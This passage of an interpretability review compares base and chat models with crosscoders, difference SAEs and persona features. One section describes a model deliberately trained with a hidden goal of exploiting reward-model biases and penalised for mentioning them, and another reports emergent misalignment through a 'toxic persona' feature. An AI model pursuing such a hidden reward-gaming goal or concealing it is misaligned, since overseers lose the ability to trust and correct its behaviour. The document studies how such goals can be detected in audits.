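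Over full responses, however, the crosscoders' reconstruction errors were at least as useful as their reconstructions for recovering the chat model's output. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports better results from an SAE trained directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' outputs, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%.

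A difference SAE is therefore better for explaining how the two models' behaviour differs. It provides less direct evidence about where a concept came from, since a difference appears whenever a concept becomes more active, even if the base model already had that concept.

### The role of template tokens

Many of the differences occur at template tokens, which mark whose turn it is. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens. One latent, which responds when the model has just refused a request, has 97% of its activations on them.

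To test how much template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The output was at least as close to the chat model's as the output they got using the more chat-specific half of the latents. Information stored at template tokens therefore seems to guide much of the reply.

However, if the base model never learned these tokens, its activations at a marker that ends the user's turn could be little more than a response to an unfamiliar symbol. A chat-only latent there might reflect the chat model's knowledge of the format, or a summary of the request that the base model would have stored elsewhere. Some of the improvement from the intervention may also come from replacing unusable activations at those positions.

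Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used plain speaker labels and still found about 225 chat-specific latents among 16,384, including one that fires at the end of an instruction. Minder and colleagues tested that L1 crosscoder for shrinkage and decoupling, and many of its chat-only latents showed signs of one or the other, but some passed. They also replaced several of the Llama models' special tokens, which had caused similar difficulties, with ordinary text such as line breaks. The BatchTopK crosscoders still found chat-only latents, most of which passed the test.

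This problem affects some latents less than others. Only 16% of the false-statement latent's activations are on template tokens, and 27% of the harmful-instructions latent's. Even for these latents, the user's words still follow a marker unfamiliar to the base model, which could affect how it processes them. Measuring the same latents on chats with plain speaker labels would be a more direct test.

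### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

When finetuning combines supervised training with reinforcement learning, a comparison with the base model can't show which one produced a latent. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two methods by training two copies of the same base model on the same problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other was rewarded for correct final answers. They then compared both copies with the base model using a crosscoder with three directions per latent.

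Supervised finetuning produced many latents that were mostly specific to the finetuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The pattern held for two Qwen models, and two-model crosscoders gave a similar result for a Llama model. The difference is plausible because imitation trains the model to reproduce every step of another model's reasoning, whereas rewarding the answer lets it use methods it already has.

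However, the training used only 47,000 mathematics problems, with no chat or safety data, and reinforcement learning from people's judgements of tone or harmfulness might have different effects. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, and Shi and colleagues identified model-specific latents by the lengths of their directions, so some of the features that appear to be new could be artifacts. The BatchTopK crosscoder for the Qwen reasoning model had no exclusive latents after further reinforcement learning, which fits Shi and colleagues' conclusion. But the medical finetuning also produced none, so their absence may have more to do with narrow training or the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents.

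### New concepts and old ones in new places

Latent Scaling checks the base model only on the tokens where a latent fires, so a latent that passes could still represent a concept the base model already had, which finetuning made active in new contexts. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma contains likely examples. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two fired mainly in different contexts, as one would expect if both models had the concept but used it differently. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no matches this close between its chat-only latents and the latents also used for the base model. This makes reuse of an existing direction less likely there, but finetuning could have rotated the direction, or the dictionary could lack a latent for the original concept.

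Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that their crosscoders had nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to the base and finetuned models, and that the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. If finetuning mainly added concepts, the finetuned model should have more exclusive latents. One explanation is that many of these latents are altered versions of the same concept. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing, while the finetuned version might also respond to the request that prompted the refusal. In simulations, concepts that were seldom active in both models at once did appear as matching sets of exclusive latents. But the open-source crosscoder on Gemma showed no such symmetry, so the pattern may depend on Anthropic's models or training data.

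## Pretraining concepts that finetuning ties to the Assistant

Some features fire in nearly every chat even though they represent something the model learned before finetuning. The clearest example comes from a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal. They chose the documents that taught the model about the goal, so they know where the concept came from.

### A concept that fires in every chat

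In reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. A reward model can be biased, giving higher scores for things that don't make an answer better. The hidden-goal model learned about such biases from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, poems followed by an extra verse about the poem, and answers about law that advise calling 9-1-1.

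The researchers then finetuned the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. They left others out of this training, including those about poems and 9-1-1, but the model began to act on these too. It seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

In the same paper as their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the invented documents but no chats. In that kind of text, one feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the study or the biases it described. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. In chat format, the feature fired on all 100. Without the format, it fired only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

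Five related features were harder to interpret from their top examples. They fired on 19%, 68%, 92%, 100% and 100% of the prompts in chat format, and none fired on more than 3% of the prompts without it.

The model learned the concept of reward-model biases from invented documents, not from finetuning. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning most likely tied the concept to the Assistant character because this was the simplest way to make the model pursue the goal in every conversation. However, they compared two formats in one finetuned model. The documents were about how developers train AI models, so they could have created part of the link. Running the model from just before finetuning on the same 100 prompts would test this.

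The reward-model-bias features also affect what the model writes. It usually follows a poem with a rhyme about the poem. In one such reply, suppressing the features reduced the probability of starting that rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. After the model listed some law schools in a different reply, 42% of 50 sampled continuations advised calling 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote, which is another of the biases. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

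By contrast, the reward-model-bias features contributed only weakly when the model answered "Chocolate" to a question about the best ingredient to put in a soup. Features for herbs and other ordinary recipe ingredients contributed more. Finetuning had trained the chocolate bias directly, so it may have linked recipes to chocolate without involving the general concept of reward-model bias. If so, a feature for a hidden goal can be active in every chat and still explain only some of the behaviour that serves the goal.

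### Using these features to audit a model

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features tied to chats in this way could reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics. An auditor could list the features that fire on almost any chat, then read the non-chat text on which they also fire. Most of these features would probably concern dialogue, AI or helpfulness, so one for exploiting reward models would stand out.

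The reward-model-bias feature was easy to label in a dictionary trained without chats, because all the feature's examples came from documents about the biases. But such a dictionary would probably miss concepts that occur only in chats, so an auditor would also need one trained with chats.

This was also an easy case because the researchers knew the goal and the training data described it explicitly. They leave open whether their methods could find a subtler goal that no document describes. They also warn that the methods could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so an audit that finds nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

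### Format or speaker

All 100 chat prompts contained speaker labels and ended with the Assistant about to reply, so the experiment can't show whether the feature responds to the format or to the Assistant. One way to test this is to keep the format and change who is speaking.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, did this with the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. They used three kinds of conversation, all in chat format:

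- **Assistant:** a user expresses an emotion, such as anger or relief, and the model replies as itself.
- **Roleplay:** the user's messages are similar, but an instruction assigns the model a character: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy.
- **Story:** the user asks for a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

The researchers recorded which SAE features were active on the template tokens between turns and on the words "you" and "I". They then increased and decreased each candidate feature to see how the model's replies changed. Six features made role-played characters behave more like the Assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help or comforting the user. On average, these features were active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of roleplay samples. None was active in more than 2.2% of story samples.

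The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Nine features for the Assistant's traits or its identity as an AI were active in 74% of Assistant samples, 56% of roleplay samples and at most 0.1% of story samples.

Chat format alone can't explain these differences, since every sample had it. But the study can't show how common features that respond to the format are, because Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were active about equally often in every setting. This filter would have removed any feature that fires on every chat, whoever is speaking.

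The figures for stories may instead be low because the story requests lack an emotional user. In the other two settings, a user expresses feelings to someone who can respond. The feature for comforting the user may simply respond to such a user, since it fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role-played character, including the dog. The steering results are partial evidence against this explanation. When the researchers artificially activated the six Gemma trait features, five changed the behaviour of the Assistant and the role-played characters but not of characters in stories.

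Other features showed the reverse pattern. One in Llama was inactive in every Assistant sample and active in at least 99.8% of roleplay and story samples. Increasing it made the model write more fully from a character's point of view. In 12 emotional conversations of ten turns each, the feature began at zero and reached its usual roleplay level by the fourth turn, although nobody had asked the model to play a role. In 12 neutral conversations, it stayed close to zero. The format was the same throughout, so the feature must respond to something else in the conversation.

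Low feature overlap between personas is weaker evidence that a model has features for speakers. Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* found that eight personas in Gemma 2 2B shared only 21.3% of their features on average. But prompts for different personas also use different words, which would reduce the overlap even if the model had no features for speakers.

Some effects of finetuning extend beyond the Assistant's turn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a prompt in which the human gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a harmless task or a harmful one, depending on a coin flip. The model then has to complete the human's sentence about how the coin landed. It chose the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the result that led to the harmful one 1%. Over many versions of the prompt, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.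 The finetuned model also changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even though the list wasn't in chat format. These are observations of behaviour, but they suggest that features tied to the Assistant may also influence text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write.

### The case for reuse

The reward-model-bias feature could be an unusual case, since researchers planted the concept, but Marks and colleagues argue that finetuning normally reuses concepts from pretraining. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, because it has to predict what people and fictional characters will say. Finetuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the model should represent the Assistant's traits with the same features it uses for other characters.

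Finetuning data consists mostly of conversations in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. A base model can already represent such people, and adjusting those representations should be easier than learning new ones, which is a reason to expect finetuning to reuse them. The argument is weaker for behaviour that no person or character in the pretraining text displays.

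Emergent misalignment is an unintended effect in which finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used SAEs to compare models before and after such finetuning. They found several features for misaligned personas, of which a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Finetuning therefore seems to have made the Assistant resemble a kind of character the model had learned in pretraining.

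Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm fire on text in which people display those traits. When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by adding these features to its activations, the Assistant displayed the traits too. This shows that the features can influence the Assistant, but not that the Assistant normally uses them. The work on emergent misalignment provides better evidence that the model uses its persona features, because finetuning itself increased their activity.

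Marks and colleagues also cite several studies in which SAEs trained on a base model worked well on its finetuned version. This fits the small increase in reconstruction error that Galichin and colleagues measured. But new features can be too rare to raise the average error much. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance in a base model's activity unexplained, and new features in the chat model add 10 percentage points on one token in a hundred. If every token has similar variance, the unexplained share rises only to 20.1%. Those tokens could be the ones just before a reply, where the model's activity determines whether it answers or refuses.

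### The Assistant Axis

If finetuning selects a persona that already existed, the base model should distinguish assistant-like characters from others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that captures this difference. They instructed chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions per role, giving 1,200 answers per role.

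For each role $r$, the researchers averaged the model's activity over the answers that expressed the role well enough, which gave a vector $\bar h_r$. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default vector and the average over the set $R$ of roles that the model fully played:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bar h_r$$

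All the answers came from a chat model responding to a user, so the axis mainly reflects who is speaking rather than whether the text is a chat. The axis was also close to the direction along which the role vectors varied most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end of that direction, while bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other end. Steering a chat model away from the Assistant made it more likely to claim a human past or adopt another identity.

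In one of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers its chat version had written. The main directions of variation between roles were almost identical in the two models. This shows that the base model represents the same differences when it processes these answers. Because the chat model had already written the text, the test doesn't show that the base model would use those differences when generating its own.

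The other test addresses this by adding the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the base models as they complete openings such as "My job is to". Moving the activations towards the Assistant's end made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the opening was about the speaker's character, they mentioned traits such as friendliness and kindness more often.

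The direction therefore has a related but not identical meaning in the base models, where it mainly promotes helpful humans. Lu and colleagues suggest that it became associated with being an AI during finetuning. If so, it is another example of finetuning giving an existing representation a new association. Because the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, it could look much the same before and after finetuning even if finetuning had added narrower features for particular Assistant behaviours.

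### Known and unknown names

The persona evidence concerns broad traits. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues examined a more specific case, the kind of refusal Haiku gave when asked about Michael Batkin. They used SAEs trained on base Gemma 2 models with pretraining data to look for latents that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

"Do I Know This Entity?" first tested each model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The paper then calculated how much more often each latent fired on one group than on the other, and chose latents that separated the groups well for all four types of item. The best "unknown" latent fired on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", while its "known" counterpart fired on "Michael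 Jordan".

The researchers then added these directions to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar items. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a fictional player. The added vectors were very large, about twice the length of the model's normal activations at those layers, but the researchers compared the results with those for ten random latents at the same strength.

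A different intervention is better evidence that the chat model uses this direction in ordinary operation. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects in the steering tests.

Besides its role in refusal, the "unknown" direction could regulate a base model's recall of facts. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name by attending to its last token, and adding the direction at that token made them attend to it less, even for familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that finetuning repurposed this mechanism to make the chat model decline to answer.

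These latents fire on the name itself, so they resemble Haiku's "unknown name" features more than its "can't answer" features. The results show that one input to the refusal comes from the base model, but not whether finetuning created the feature that represents being unable to answer.

In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the same researchers looked for latents whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. The best one also fires on web text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. In chats, its activation on a template token just before the reply helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chat model seems to apply a concept of undisclosed information from pretraining to its own answers. The SAE came from the chat model, though, so confirming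 that the concept predates finetuning would require a comparison with the base model.

### Features that are not reused

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may find reused features more easily than new ones. A reused feature often fires on articles, stories and forum posts, which help to show what it means. If a new feature fires only in chats, researchers may have much less varied text to interpret it from. Reuse would then look more common than it is among the features that researchers can explain.

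The problem has limits, since the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK were easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues accept these latents as evidence that finetuned models don't rely entirely on old representations, but note that they make up less than 1% of the dictionary in that study. That percentage is a poor measure of their influence, however, because even a small group of latents can matter a great deal if it is active whenever the model begins a reply.

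Marks and colleagues leave open whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or represent something learned from scratch. The proportion of new features could also change, since longer finetuning gives a model more opportunity to learn new representations. They expect that this may make finetuned models less like their base models. Developers greatly increased finetuning during 2025, but Marks and colleagues' impression was that the persona selection model had not become worse at predicting the behaviour of AI assistants by the end of the year.
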